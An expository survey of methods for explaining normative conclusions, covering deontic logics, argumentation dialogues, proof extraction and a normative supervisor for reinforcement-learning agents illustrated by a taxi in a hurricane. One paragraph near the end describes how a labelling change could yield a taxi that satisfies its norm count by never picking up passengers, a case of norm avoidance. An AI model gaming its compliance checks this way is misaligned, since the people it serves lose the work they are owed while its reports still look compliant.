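The facts can also be generalizations. Germany required drivers to pay for using its highways and gave owners of cars registered in Germany a tax benefit of the same amount. Austria complained to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Ciabattoni and colleagues add a conditional for what is normally the case and two premises, that most owners of cars registered in Germany are German and that most owners of other cars are not. In their logic, it follows that normally only non-Germans have to pay, which the court regarded as indirect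 discrimination. The two traffic rules alone would not explain that conclusion, because neither mentions nationality.

The approach has trouble with conflicts of duty. In two of the three logics, F and G, Smith's two norms are inconsistent with the impossibility of satisfying both. Any statement then follows from the knowledge base, so any duty could be "explained". The weakest logic, E, tolerates such conflicts, but Ciabattoni and colleagues do not rank norms to resolve them. They also work with a fixed knowledge base and do not aim for explanations that still hold when new facts are added.

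### Principles and priorities

If a priority between norms settled a case, the agent can cite the priority. Yu and Lu (2024), in *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic*, do this for designers of self-driving cars, who need to show regulators that a design complies with the law. They attach a legal or ethical principle to each norm and rank the principles. When two arguments conflict, the comparison normally depends on the principles behind the last norm that each argument uses. An explanation of an accepted conclusion then consists of

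- the norms in an argument for it and in an argument that defends it,
- the last principles of both arguments, and
- the ranking of those principles, where there is one.

It leaves out the facts, since a listener can infer from the use of a norm that its condition holds.

In one example, a car with a passenger meets a dog on the road. Braking hard could injure the passenger. Swerving wouldn't endanger the passenger, but the car would hit either a street lamp or a tree. One chain of norms leads from the passenger's safety to a duty not to brake hard, and another leads from the dog's life to a duty to brake hard. The principle that citizens' lives come first outranks the principle that an animal's life is worth more than property, so the car swerves. It hits the tree rather than the lamp because the manufacturer would rather damage its own car than public property.

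The explanation for not braking hard cites the principle about citizens' lives and the norms that protect the passenger. It leaves out the dog and the ranking of the principles, because the winning argument defeats its rival without help and so counts as its own defender. Yet the dog is why anyone would ask for an explanation. Yu and Lu hold that an explanation of a design should give reasons for rejecting conflicting alternatives, but their definition does not guarantee this. The explanation for hitting the tree includes both principles and their ranking, but only because the argument for swerving relies on them.

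Yu and Lu also do not use undercutting attacks. They argue that someone who considers a norm inapplicable should give a legal ground, and that this amounts to stating a norm with the opposite conclusion and a higher principle. This works well for exceptions, since denying a duty in their logic means granting a permission. It works less well for Jones's duty to help, because no higher principle requires her to stay at home. That duty becomes inapplicable only because her other duties must be consistent with her staying there.

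### Extracting a proof

Programs that compute duties usually compute all of them at once. Houdini, a reasoner for defeasible logic written in Java, starts from the facts and applies rules until nothing new follows. This produces one graph in which the support for all the conclusions is mixed together. *Extraction of Defeasible Proofs as Explanations*, by Pasetto, Cristani and colleagues, describes how to extract the part of the graph that explains one conclusion.

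A defeasible conclusion needs more than supporting rules, so the extracted proof must also include the rules that defeat the opposing ones. In their example, a taxonomist sees a platypus for the first time. Its milk, fur and warm blood each suggest that it is a mammal, but its eggs, venomous spurs and duck-like bill each suggest that it is not. The taxonomist ranks milk above eggs, fur above venom and warm blood above the bill. No single trait beats all three objections, so the proof cites milk, fur and warm blood.

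Houdini needs one small addition to do this. When it first derives a statement, it records how many steps the statement is from the facts. To extract a proof, it works back from the conclusion, following only links to statements with a lower number, so it cannot go in circles and must eventually reach the facts. The time grows at most with n² · m, where n is the number of basic statements and their negations and m is the number of rules. Extraction therefore takes far less time than checking stability.

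The extracted proof has the smallest possible depth, but it doesn't necessarily cite the fewest reasons. The taxonomist also knows that an animal with fur and warm blood can regulate its temperature, and ranks this ability above both venom and the bill. Milk and temperature regulation would be enough to beat all three objections, but a proof that uses them is one step deeper. Pasetto and colleagues also leave out the chains of reasoning that lead to the objections, so a reader learns that three traits support the conclusion, but not that each one beats a particular objection.

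The 2023 method does not cover obligations and permissions. "Proof extraction for explanations in defeasible deontic logic" addresses the extension to both. LoDEx lists it as a 2026 article by Pasetto, Governatori, Buriola and Cristani in the *Journal of Logic and Computation*.

### One obstacle, six explanations

The criteria are easiest to compare on a single case. Drivers must keep right (⊤, k). If there is an obstacle ahead, they must pull out (o, ¬k), unless there is also oncoming traffic, in which case they must keep right (o ∧ c, k). Drivers must also have their lights on at night. It is night, there is an obstacle, and there is no information about oncoming traffic. For methods that rank norms, suppose that each exception is stronger than the rule it limits. Suppose also that the obstacle norm serves road safety, that the general rule serves the smooth flow of traffic, and that safety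 outranks smooth flow. Why should the driver pull out?

| Criterion | What the driver would cite |
|---|---|
| Related admissibility | There is an obstacle and the norm about obstacles applies, which also makes the duty to keep right inapplicable. |
| Stable explanation | The obstacle is not enough. An obstacle with no oncoming traffic would be. |
| Minimal explanation in Åqvist's logics | There is an obstacle, the norm about obstacles holds, and the driver can either comply or not. |
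| Difference-making facts | There is an obstacle, rather than an obstacle with oncoming traffic. |
| Last principle | The norm about obstacles serves road safety. |
| Proof extraction | There is an obstacle, so pull out. |

None of them includes the lights. The passenger can learn what happened to the duty to keep right only from related admissibility, but without a ranking of norms he could use the same method to explain why he should keep right.

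Ranking the norms would settle the conflict, but the explanation would then omit the duty to keep right. If a stronger norm cancels the attack from a weaker one, nothing attacks the argument for pulling out, so that argument alone counts as a complete explanation. The last-principle explanation and the extracted proof omit the duty too. All three leave out an objection once a priority has defeated it, even though such an objection is often what prompted the question. An agent should therefore choose what to cite before it discards the defeated attacks, and give the priority as its reply to the objection.

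Åqvist's strongest logic, G, has a different problem with this case. In G, the duty to keep right and the duty to pull out for an obstacle together imply that there ought not to be an obstacle. This treats the exception as a violation. The same kind of inference would be right for Jones, who ought not to have stayed at home, but the driver has done nothing wrong by coming across a fallen tree.

The best choice also depends on what the passenger already knows, which none of the six criteria covers. A passenger who can see the tree but does not know the traffic code needs to hear the norm. If the passenger knows the code but is looking at a phone, the explanation needs to mention the tree.

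## Explaining one duty in contrast to another

If a passenger asks "Why are you pulling out?", the driver has little idea what the passenger doesn't understand. The question "Why are you pulling out, when you have to keep right?" shows the driver that the passenger knows the general rule but not what overrides it here.

People usually want contrastive explanations. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed over 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of something else, even if they don't say what. Philosophers call this alternative the foil.

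### What a foil adds

In *Making a Difference*, Lipton discusses a famine in India. A peasant may blame the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government for not storing enough food. Both can be right, because they have different foils in mind. The drought explains why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, while the lack of reserves explains why there is one in India rather than in other countries with the same drought.

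Lipton holds that a contrastive explanation cites a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. The philosopher David Lewis said he went to Monash University in 1979, rather than Oxford, because Monash invited him. Lipton points out that this explains the choice only if Oxford did not invite him too.

A good explanation is much easier to give when it contrasts an event with a foil, a particular alternative to it. Listing conditions that together guarantee a real event is nearly impossible, but finding what made the difference between the event and the foil is often easy. Lipton calls this "sufficiency on the cheap". He imagines a car owner who is shown how the black smoke from her car follows from the laws of nature and the complete state of the car. She still wouldn't know what to repair, since many of the causes of the smoke also keep the engine running. She needs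 to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

A bare list of reasons for a duty can be just as unhelpful to someone who thinks that another duty prevails.

*Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) reports that Dennis Temple disputed in 1988 that contrastive questions are special. He argued that "Why this rather than that?" means "Why this and not that?", an ordinary question about a longer statement. Lipton replied that an answer to the longer question would have to explain both halves completely, which is more than the person asking wants to know.

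### Why "despite" asks for more than "rather than"

Van Berkel and Straßer apply the idea of contrast to duties, but the questions in their 2024 model have the form "Why ought I to do this, despite my duty to do that?" Someone who asks why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell need not think that anything was pushing it down. But when Jones asks why she ought not to tell her neighbours she is coming, despite her duty to tell them, she has in mind a reason for the opposite conclusion, and giving her a reason for not telling them doesn't rebut it.

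The agent also can't just explain one duty and then say that it rules out the other. Lipton rejects this two-step method for events, and it is no better for duties. In Smith's dilemma, the agent could explain Smith's duty to prevent the crime and conclude that Smith has no duty to return the borrowed weapon. But it could also explain his duty to return the weapon and conclude, in the same way, that he has no duty to prevent the crime.

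### The moves and who has to prove what

The model is a dialogue between an explainer, here an agent, and an explainee, here Jones. Its first four moves are fixed:

1. The agent commands Jones to do something.
2. Jones asks why she ought to do it, despite a duty to do something else. The commanded duty is the claim, and the other duty is the counter-claim.
3. The agent gives an argument for the claim.
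4. The agent asks Jones what supports the counter-claim.

After that, the players can only put forward arguments, each against an earlier move by the other player. To attack an argument, a player has to conclude that some of the norms it uses are inapplicable, singly or jointly. No player may use the same argument twice against the same move.

Jones needs two arguments to answer the fourth move. One supports the counter-claim. The other has nothing after its arrow and shows that the reasons for the claim and the counter-claim clash, using constraints if necessary. The agent then attacks her argument for the counter-claim. Jones can object to this attack directly or show that it clashes with reasons the agent has used elsewhere in the dialogue.

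This divides the burden of proof. The agent has to defend the claim and defeat the argument for the counter-claim. Jones has to prove that the two duties conflict and, if she thinks the agent is contradicting itself, prove that as well. Neither player may assume that the claim or the counter-claim follows from the norms.

### Conditions of success

An explanatory dialogue succeeds if it meets four conditions:

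- The agent gives an argument for the claim and can meet every objection to it, including objections to its own replies.
- There is an argument for the counter-claim that is incompatible with the agent's argument, which means that no stable extension contains both.
- The agent attacks the argument for the counter-claim and can meet every objection to this attack.
- The reasons the agent uses to defend the claim are compatible with those it uses against the counter-claim.

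The last condition rules out an agent that justifies the two parts of its answer with incompatible duties. Suppose Smith asks why he ought to call the police, despite his duty to catch a train. The agent could say he ought to call them because he must prevent the crime, and that he need not catch the train because he has to return the weapon first. Each part of this answer is defensible, but Smith can't both prevent the crime and return the weapon.

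A dialogue is semi-successful if the agent can defend the claim but Jones can't show that the counter-claim conflicts with it. For example, suppose it is still morning and Jones can go to her neighbours. She asks why she ought to water her plants, despite her duty to help. The agent cites the norm about the plants, and Jones has no argument that the two duties conflict. Any other dialogue is unsuccessful, for instance if the agent has no argument for the claim or can't answer an objection. Van Berkel and Straßer apply these verdicts to saturated dialogues, in which the players have made every argument they can, so the result doesn't depend on how well anyone argues.

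The first two conditions are decisive. If a stable extension contains the argument for the claim, and the argument for the counter-claim is incompatible with it, then the extension also contains an argument that attacks the one for the counter-claim, because a stable extension attacks every argument outside it. An agent that takes all its replies from one such extension will be coherent.

### Why Jones must not tell her neighbours

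In the evening, Jones is staying at home and can no longer go. She and the agent can use the following arguments.

| | Argument | In words |
|---|---|---|
| A | ¬hᶠ, (¬h, ¬t) ⇒ ¬tᵒ | She is not going, so she ought not to tell. |
| B | ¬hᶜ ⇒ ¬(⊤, h) | Her duties must fit with her staying at home, so the norm about helping can't count. |
| D | (⊤, h), (h, t) ⇒ tᵒ | She ought to help, and to tell if she does, so she ought to tell. |
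| E | ¬hᶠ, (⊤, h), (h, t) ⇒ ¬(¬h, ¬t) | Because of the norms behind D, the norm against telling can't count. |
| X | ¬hᶠ, (⊤, h), (h, t), (¬h, ¬t) ⇒ | The reasons in A and D clash. |

The dialogue then goes as follows:

1. The agent commands Jones not to tell her neighbours she is coming.
2. She asks why not, despite her duty to tell them.
3. The agent puts forward A.
4. It asks her what supports a duty to tell.
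5. Jones objects to A with E.
6. The agent answers E with B. She has no reply, because nothing can attack B.
7. Jones supports her counter-claim with D.
8. She uses X to show that D conflicts with A.
9. The agent attacks D with B, and again she has no reply.

The agent has relied only on A and B, which are compatible, so Jones can't accuse it of incoherence, and the explanation succeeds. In plain terms, the agent has told her that she ought not to tell because she isn't going, and that her duty to tell depended on a duty to help that can no longer guide her.

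The agent could have taken more steps with E by arguing from (h, t) and (¬h, ¬t) that the norm about helping is inapplicable. Jones could then have attacked (h, t), and the agent would have needed B to answer her. Van Berkel and Straßer's theorem about undisputed arguments guarantees a shorter route in such cases.

### The reverse question

Suppose the agent instead commands Jones to tell her neighbours, and she asks why she should, given her duty not to tell. The agent puts forward D. Jones answers with B, and the agent has no reply, so the explanation has already failed.

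The agent then asks what supports the counter-claim, and Jones gives A, using X to show the conflict. The agent attacks A with E, and Jones defeats E with B. She has now refuted the command and defended the opposite duty. She could also show that the agent's position is incoherent, because both D and E use the norm about helping, which conflicts with the constraint ¬hᶜ.

In the failed dialogue, Jones herself gives a good explanation of why she has no duty to tell. A program could simulate both sides of such a dialogue before it issues a command, and withhold any command it can't defend.

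### When both questions succeed

The rules have two versions, one for each standard of acceptance. In both, the agent can reply only once to each objection. The credulous version forbids the explainee to repeat an argument within a single line of the dialogue, while the strict sceptical version places this restriction on the agent instead. Jones gets the same answers under both versions.

In Smith's case, the outcome depends on whether the credulous or the strict rules apply. When the agent argues that Smith ought to prevent the crime, Smith objects with the norm about returning the weapon, and the agent replies with the norm about the crime. Smith's objection also works against this reply, but he may repeat it only under the strict rules. The agent then loses because it may not repeat its reply. Under the credulous rules, the agent has the last word and wins.

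Under the credulous rules, Smith therefore gets a successful explanation of why he ought to prevent the crime despite his duty to return the weapon, and an equally successful explanation of the reverse. This is awkward, because he presumably asked to find out which duty prevails. It would be better to use the strict rules for contrastive questions. If the agent uses the credulous rules, it should also try the reverse question and, when both explanations succeed, tell Smith that his norms don't determine which duty prevails.

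### False contrasts

Van Berkel and Straßer end their paper with five challenges for their model. One is that people sometimes see a conflict between duties where there is none. A good explainer would notice this and argue that the two duties are compatible, and the questioner could then withdraw or replace the contrast. The model includes neither step. When Jones asks about her plants in the morning, she fails to prove a conflict, but nobody tells her that she can both water the plants and help her neighbours.

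The result is worse if she asks the same question in the evening. B now defeats her argument for helping, so that argument is in no stable extension. By the definition above, it is incompatible with every other argument, including the one for watering the plants. The dialogue counts as fully successful, but it leaves the impression that watering the plants conflicted with helping the neighbours.

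A stricter test would solve this. It could require Jones to produce a clash in which every reason is needed and to which both arguments contribute a norm. X passes this test, but the supposed clash between watering and helping fails because the plants aren't needed.

Some contrasts are reasonable even though the two sides are compatible. For example, Lipton's question of why Jane rather than Frank won the philosophy prize makes sense even if the committee sometimes awards two. Similarly, in the dispute over the German highway charge, an Austrian driver could ask why he has to bear the cost when the owner of a car registered in Germany gets the money back through a tax benefit. He sees that both could be made to pay, but wants to know what difference between them justifies the unequal treatment. The dialogue model doesn't cover that question because it compares only duties that one set of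 norms and facts imposes together.

### Exceptions and permissions

The model also doesn't identify the kind of conflict, which is another of the five challenges. Jones learns that a norm is inapplicable, but not whether she has violated it or falls under an exception. *An Argumentative Approach for Explaining Preemption in Soft-Constraint Based Norms* (2024) deals with how one norm can pre-empt another, and proves that whenever its theory makes something obligatory or forbidden, there is an explanation of why. But a verdict can have an explanation without following from the theory, because two norms at the same level can require and forbid the same thing, and then each verdict has an explanation. The paper leaves automatic detection of such conflicts to future work.

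A third challenge is that the calculus can't yet express permissions or priorities between norms. Without priorities, the strict rules yield no successful explanation of why a driver who has to pull out for an obstacle may disregard the duty to keep right.

Adding permissions would require more than a new label because, as van Berkel and Straßer note, permissions generally do not reinstate obligations. In a dialogue, the ordinary rules of defence restore an argument when the attack on it is defeated. Suppose ambulances have permission to stay in their lane in front of an obstacle. This permission defeats the duty to pull out, which had defeated the duty to keep right. The rules would then restore the duty to keep right, even though the permission doesn't oblige an ambulance driver to stay in her lane.

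Yu and Lu already allow for permissions and ranked principles behind norms, and their system can list further principles if a user asks for more. But their definition of an explanation starts from a single conclusion, so it does not include the duty the user thinks should prevail.

### What the listener knows

The dialogue model assumes a very unusual listener. Jones has to know every norm and fact in the knowledge base, derive a clash when the agent asks her to justify her contrast, and raise every possible objection. But she can't appeal to a norm that the knowledge base lacks. If she believes she promised to phone her neighbours whatever happens, she can't bring up the promise unless someone has recorded it.

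Van Berkel and Straßer call this the challenge of cognitive adequacy. A good explainer tries to find out what the other person does not understand and explains that. It may have to ask questions, choose its arguments strategically and keep a model of what the person believes. Their knowledge bases may be incomplete and may have nothing in common, and the explainer has to track what each side commits to during the conversation.

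*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a method from planning research that could help. In model reconciliation, a robot tailors its explanation to what a person believes about the robot's model of its task. The foil can remain unstated, since it may be any plan that makes sense on the person's version of the model. To apply this to duties, the agent would keep an estimate of Jones's knowledge base beside its own. If her version lacks the norm against telling, the agent should state the norm. If she knows all the norms but thinks she can still get to her neighbours in time, it should tell her that it is too late.

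LoDEx's publication list includes a more recent proposal, "A Conversation-Based Approach to Doxastic and Deontic Inference", which Van Berkel, Blaž Istenič Urh and Isabella Cissel wrote for the 2026 conference on Computational Models of Argument (COMMA). "Doxastic" means concerning belief, so the approach covers beliefs as well as duties. Covering both would help explain duties, because people who question a duty often dispute the facts behind it. In the 2024 model, Jones can attack a norm but cannot challenge the claim that she is staying at home.

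### Duties that rest on earlier cases

The last of the five challenges is casuistry, or reasoning from cases. Doctors, ethicists and judges often argue that a new case resembles an old one and should get the same verdict, without stating a general norm. Suppose a hospital respected an adult's refusal of a blood transfusion but gave a young child one against the parents' wishes. A sixteen-year-old who refuses a transfusion resembles both patients. To explain what the doctors ought to do, an agent has to weigh these resemblances, and the rules for detaching obligations from norms don't help it do so.

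Luca Redondi, a researcher in the LoDEx project, has taken up this problem. In a talk at the *1st LoDEx Workshop on Logical Methods for Deontic Explanations* (2025), he presented casuistry as a dialogue game based on argumentation. Formal models of legal precedent focus on whether earlier decisions strictly force the outcome of a new case, but in *Defeasible Case-Based Reasoning in Ethics* (COMMA 2026), Redondi holds that ethical precedents only inform arguments that other considerations can defeat. His model uses a sequent calculus to generate presumptive arguments from precedents and Dung's methods to determine which to accept.

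For the sixteen-year-old, such a calculus could produce one argument from each earlier patient. The model seems a suitable basis for contrastive dialogues about cases because, like van Berkel and Straßer's, it consists of a calculus for arguments and a theory of acceptance. The main difficulty would be explaining why one resemblance matters more than another.

When discussing cases, people can also ask a different type of contrastive question, which Miller calls bi-factual. It compares two things that both happened, as in "Why are you treating me when you respected her refusal?", rather than something that happened with something that didn't. He cites a study in which some clinicians using a diagnostic system in intensive care wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis. The answer to a bi-factual question is a relevant difference between the cases,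 which is also what the Austrian driver wanted to hear.

### Whether contrastive explanations help people

No experiment appears to have tested whether contrastive explanations of duties help anyone. Van Berkel and Straßer support their model with theorems and the Jones example. Research on other kinds of software does at least show that people want contrasts. According to Miller, one user study found that "Why not?" questions are important in applications that respond to their surroundings. Another found that users of a virtual pilot particularly looked for information about contrast cases.

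*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) provides the closest test of the explanations themselves. BDI agents are programs that choose actions based on their beliefs, desires and intentions. Winikoff extended a mechanism for answering "Why did you do X?" so that it could also answer "Why did you do X instead of F?", and a computational evaluation showed that the contrastive answers were significantly shorter. In a study with human participants, he found some evidence that people preferred these answers and that the answers increased their trust, their sense of understanding the system and their confidence that it was correct.

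The study also compared explanations with no explanation. To Winikoff's surprise, explaining had no clear benefit, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none.

These results concern actions, not duties, and feeling that one understands a system differs from understanding it. Still, the results are a warning for the dialogue model, which makes explanations longer. A contrastive answer in Lipton's sense leaves out whatever the two alternatives share, but a successful dialogue about Jones contains the complete case for not telling, her case for telling, a proof that they conflict, and the defeat of her case. This is close to Temple's reading of contrastive questions, in which both halves need a full explanation.

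The length is justified when someone wants to contest a duty, because they can then challenge every step. For most listeners, the agent would do better to work through the dialogue privately and report only arguments A and B in plain words. If Jones already knows the norms, the agent need only say "you're not going".

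## Software agents that apply norms and report their reasons

Before an agent gives Jones an argument, it has to check that the argument can be derived in the deontic argument calculus. Van Berkel and Sabatini do this by working backwards from the proposed argument, breaking it down. Working forwards from the rules is a poor way to check, because the cut rule lets a derivation pass through any formula and the search has no natural end.

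### Taking an argument apart

For each norm, Van Berkel and Sabatini's procedure checks whether the other reasons satisfy the norm's condition and whether the norm's output helps to establish the conclusion. Each check leads to a problem with one norm fewer. They call the resulting branching structure a decomposition tree.

Take the rules for receiving a guest. If a guest is coming (p), you ought to cook (q). If a guest is coming and you cook, you ought to lay the table (r). A guest is coming, and the proposed argument concludes that you ought to lay the table and cook:

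pᶠ, (p, q), (p ∧ q, r) ⇒ (r ∧ q)ᵒ

In the version with chaining but without cases or throughput, a program can start with the norm about the table.

- Is the condition of (p ∧ q, r) met? pᶠ, (p, q) ⇒ (p ∧ q)ᶠ
  - Is the condition of (p, q) met? pᶠ ⇒ pᶠ
  - Does its output help? pᶠ, qᶠ ⇒ (p ∧ q)ᶠ
- Does the output of (p ∧ q, r) help? rᵒ, pᶠ, (p, q) ⇒ (r ∧ q)ᵒ
  - Is the condition of (p, q) met? pᶠ ⇒ pᶠ
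  - Does its output help? rᵒ, qᵒ ⇒ (r ∧ q)ᵒ

The four innermost lines contain no norms, and all of them hold in classical logic, so the calculus can derive the argument.

The procedure labels q differently in the two halves. When it checks whether the condition p ∧ q is met, it treats the cooking as done and writes qᶠ, so that one duty can trigger another. When it checks whether the norms yield the conclusion, it writes qᵒ and drops the fact p, because without throughput a fact cannot help establish an obligation.

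A program that started with the norm about cooking would fail, because it would have to check the condition p ∧ q with only the fact p available. An argument is derivable if at least one order succeeds, so the program may have to try several.

Sometimes no ordering of the norms works. Suppose you ought to cook if the table is laid, (r, q), and ought to lay the table if a guest is coming and you cook, (p ∧ q, r). Each norm's condition includes what the other norm requires. Whichever norm the program starts with, it ends up with a condition that p alone does not satisfy, so these norms give you no duty to cook. Horty excluded circular defaults for the same reason when he required every condition to trace back to the facts.

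The search ends because each step removes a norm and adds no new material. Every formula in the tree is part of a formula in the original argument. In versions with reasoning by cases, it may also be an atomic sentence from that argument or the negation of such a sentence.

Reasoning by cases needs an extra step. The driver whose sensor reports "night or mist" has the argument (n ∨ m)ᶠ, (n, l), (m, l) ⇒ lᵒ. The procedure first lists every complete description of the situation in terms of n, m and l that fits the report. There are six, because three combinations of night and mist fit, each with the lights on or off. It then builds a tree for each description. If it is night without mist, nothing triggers the norm about mist, so the procedure sets that norm aside for this description only.

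A program can use the same trees to check an argument that a norm is inapplicable. It puts the norm back among the reasons and looks for an obligation that the constraints rule out. If the reasons support any such obligation, they also support the negation of the conjunction of all the constraints, so the program can test that single formula instead of guessing which obligation to try. To check ¬hᶜ ⇒ ¬(⊤, h) for Jones, it breaks down (⊤, h) ⇒ hᵒ into ⇒ ⊤ᶠ and hᵒ ⇒ hᵒ, both of which hold.

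Less is known about how much computation the program needs. In the version used for the guest, the number of lines at the ends of a tree doubles with each norm, so an argument with ten norms has 1,024 such lines, and the program may need more than one tree. With reasoning by cases, the number of descriptions can double with each atomic sentence. A well-written program would avoid much of this work by reusing results, but van Berkel and Sabatini report no running times. They conjecture that refined procedures for two of the versions that reason by cases could match complexity bounds that Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas established in 2023 with a different calculus.

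The procedure also needs someone to propose the argument. In versions without cases, a single untriggered norm among the reasons makes every order fail, so a program cannot submit the whole traffic code. It could first compute the reusable output, note which norms that calculation triggers, and choose its reasons from those. Van Berkel and Sabatini hope to use their method in explanatory dialogues, where the players could derive new arguments and retract any that turn out not to be derivable. Existing agents that act under norms use other reasoning programs.

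### A supervisor for agents that learn

Reinforcement learning trains an agent through rewards and punishments. The agent tries out actions and learns to estimate how much reward each will eventually bring in a given situation. Its learned policy is to choose the action with the highest estimate. An agent rewarded only for delivering passengers therefore learns nothing about taking shelter from a hurricane.

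The normative supervisor, which dates from 2021, adds norms to such an agent from outside. It translates the current situation and the norms into defeasible deontic logic and passes them to a theorem prover called SPINdle (Neufeld, 2022, *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*). The time needed to compute conclusions in this logic grows only linearly with the size of the theory, which matters because the supervisor has to run at every step.

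The supervisor's theories include constitutive norms, under which one thing counts as another. In Neufeld's traffic example, a driver may not proceed at a red light but may turn right there if it is safe. Human drivers understand this without explanation, but a program needs a norm under which turning right counts as proceeding, or it cannot recognize the permission as an exception to the prohibition. It also needs a definition of safety, for instance that coming within a metre of another object counts as unsafe.

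The supervisor can block forbidden actions. If every action breaks a norm, it scores the actions and allows only those that violate the norms least. It can also punish violations during training. Neufeld tested this second use on a version of the video game Pac-Man, with norms that required Pac-Man to be "benevolent", which meant not eating ghosts even though eating them earns points. The agent learned to leave the ghosts alone, regardless of the size of the punishment.

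### The Normative Narrator

Neufeld and van Berkel rebuilt the supervisor so that it could also explain its decisions. Their Normative Narrator uses answer set programming, in which a programmer writes rules and a solver returns answer sets, collections of statements that the rules jointly support. The rules can refer to missing information, as in "birds fly unless they are known to be exceptions". A solver called deolingo adds obligations and prohibitions to this language. It works with xclingo, a program that traces each statement in an answer set back through the rules that produced it.

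At each step, the Narrator proceeds as follows:

1. A labeller lists, for every available action, the facts that would hold if the agent took it.
2. A knowledge base adds general information, such as where a move north from a given square leads. A norm base, written by the user, adds the norms, each with an optional explanation in English.
3. For each action, deolingo computes an answer set that contains the resulting facts and duties.
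4. A filter counts the violations in each answer set and keeps the actions with the fewest.
5. If several actions remain and all of them break a norm, an optional step compares the values behind the violated norms.
6. The agent chooses among the remaining actions according to its learned policy.

A user can ask for an explanation at any time by naming a situation and an action. The Narrator can also penalize the agent during training for any action that the filter would have removed.

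*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) represents an obligation for an answer set solver as a global constraint, which eliminates every answer set in which the obligation is unmet. This representation is intuitive, and the paper uses it to resolve several old paradoxes of deontic logic. But while such a constraint is in force, the solver has no answer set in which to count a violation. The Narrator has to keep answer sets that contain violations because its agent often faces situations where every action breaks some norm.

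Counting violations is risky because it treats them all alike. Suppose one action breaks only the duty to seek safety, while another breaks two minor paperwork rules. The filter keeps the first and discards the second before any comparison of values. The count also depends on drafting, just as the cottage rules did, because splitting one duty into two makes a breach of it count twice.

Weights would avoid the first problem. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that assigns a value to each goal and a penalty to breaking each norm, then picks the plan with the highest total. In one example, an agent plans relief after an earthquake. Organizing a camp for survivors is worth 18 points, and building its shelter too soon after a tremor carries a penalty of 5, so a plan that breaks this norm to set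 up the camp still gains 13. However, somebody has to supply these numbers, and they would do little to explain to a survivor why the shelter was built during the aftershocks.

If norms are ranked strictly and there is always some risk of breaking the most important one, an agent may neglect its goal and all its lesser duties to reduce that risk very slightly. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler describe this problem in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, and therefore let a large improvement on a lesser norm outweigh a slight loss on a more important one. The Narrator is less exposed to this problem because it ranks values only when the count is tied.

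### A taxi in a hurricane

Neufeld and van Berkel tested the Narrator on a simulated taxi that drives through a maze and earns a reward for delivering a passenger to the right place. They added rain that can turn into a hurricane, a shelter, and a home that may be at risk of flooding. The norm base contains these norms:

- A hurricane counts as an emergency.
- Being at the shelter counts as being safe, and so does being at home if there is no flood risk.
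- With a passenger aboard, the taxi ought to be at the destination. If it is not there, it ought to be heading there.
- In an emergency, the taxi ought to be at a safe place. If it is not at one, it ought to be heading for one.
- In an emergency, the taxi may be away from the destination.

The duties to head somewhere are contrary-to-duty obligations, like Jones's duty not to tell. The taxi needs them because it cannot be at the destination the moment a passenger gets in.

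Training lasted for two million steps. Neufeld and van Berkel then measured the taxi's behaviour over 100 episodes, with and without the Narrator.

| | Without the Narrator | With the Narrator |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers delivered | 98% | 55% |
| Violations per episode of the duty to be at a safe place | 10.01 | 7.98 |
| … to head for safety | 6.97 | 0 |
| … to be at the destination | 2.66 | 6.24 |
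| … to head for the destination | 0.39 | 0 |

With the Narrator, the taxi always headed for safety when required, and the average number of violations per episode fell from about 20 to about 14. Many of the remaining violations are hardly misconduct, because each step on the way to the shelter counts as a breach of the duty to be at a safe place. Each step of a trip with a passenger likewise breaches the duty to be at the destination until the taxi arrives, so longer trips produce more violations.

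The fall in deliveries is large. Neufeld and van Berkel explain that the taxi sometimes waits at a safe place for so long that the episode ends before it can pick up or drop off the passenger. The norms require the taxi to sit out a hurricane, so some of the missing deliveries are a sign that the Narrator works. The published figures do not show how many. A test with a longer time limit, or separate results for episodes without a hurricane, would help to estimate the number.

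The outcome also depends on when the labeller lists a passenger as aboard. Once the taxi picks up a passenger, it breaches the duty to be at the destination. If the labels for the pick-up action already listed the passenger as aboard, that action would break one more norm than driving past, and on a calm day the filter would block it. The taxi still makes deliveries, so the labeller presumably lists the passenger as aboard only from the next step. A small change in the labels could therefore produce a taxi that breaks no rules because it never picks anyone up. LoDEx lists a 2025 paper by Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues on norm avoidance in reinforcement learning.

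### Why the taxi went west

In the worked example, a taxi passenger in a hurricane asks to go east, towards a hotel. The taxi goes west instead, and the passenger demands to know why.

The Narrator's answer has two tiers, a structure Neufeld and van Berkel take from the argumentation theorist Ralph Johnson. The first tier lists the reasons for and against each action. For going west, these include the emergency, the fact that the taxi would be heading for safety, the duty to be at a safe place, and a total of three violations.

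The second tier deals with the conflict. It begins with a trace of the norms involved, which runs roughly as follows:

- The taxi fulfils its duty to head for safety.
  - It is going towards the shelter, which counts as going towards safety.
  - It has to head there because it is not yet at a safe place.
  - It ought to be at a safe place because there is a hurricane, which counts as an emergency.
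- The taxi does not fulfil its duty to head for the destination.
  - It has to head there because it has a passenger and is not yet at the destination.

Going east or north would also break three norms, so the three actions tie. The last part of the answer resolves the tie by comparing values. East and north serve the taxi's duty to its passenger but oppose safety, while west does the reverse. Safety ranks higher, so west is the only action left. This contrastive explanation is fairly good because it includes the passenger's own reason for going east and the ranking that defeats it.

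But the tie exists only because Neufeld and van Berkel created a conflict by leaving out the permission to be away from the destination in an emergency. With that permission in force, going west would break one norm, since the taxi is not yet safe, and going east would break two. The taxi would go west because that breaks fewer norms, without appealing to values. The trace covers only duties that the taxi fulfils or fails to fulfil, so it would no longer mention the destination. The passenger would learn why the taxi was heading for the shelter but not why the duty to take them to the hotel did not apply. To explain that, the trace would also have to show the permission and the duty it cancels.

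One of the rules printed in the paper does not quite fit the example either. Under that rule, an action opposes safety if it does not fulfil the taxi's duty to be at a safe place. Going west also fails to fulfil that duty, because the taxi has not arrived yet. To get the published verdict, the program must compare the actions by whether they lead towards safety.

### What the filter explains and what the policy decides

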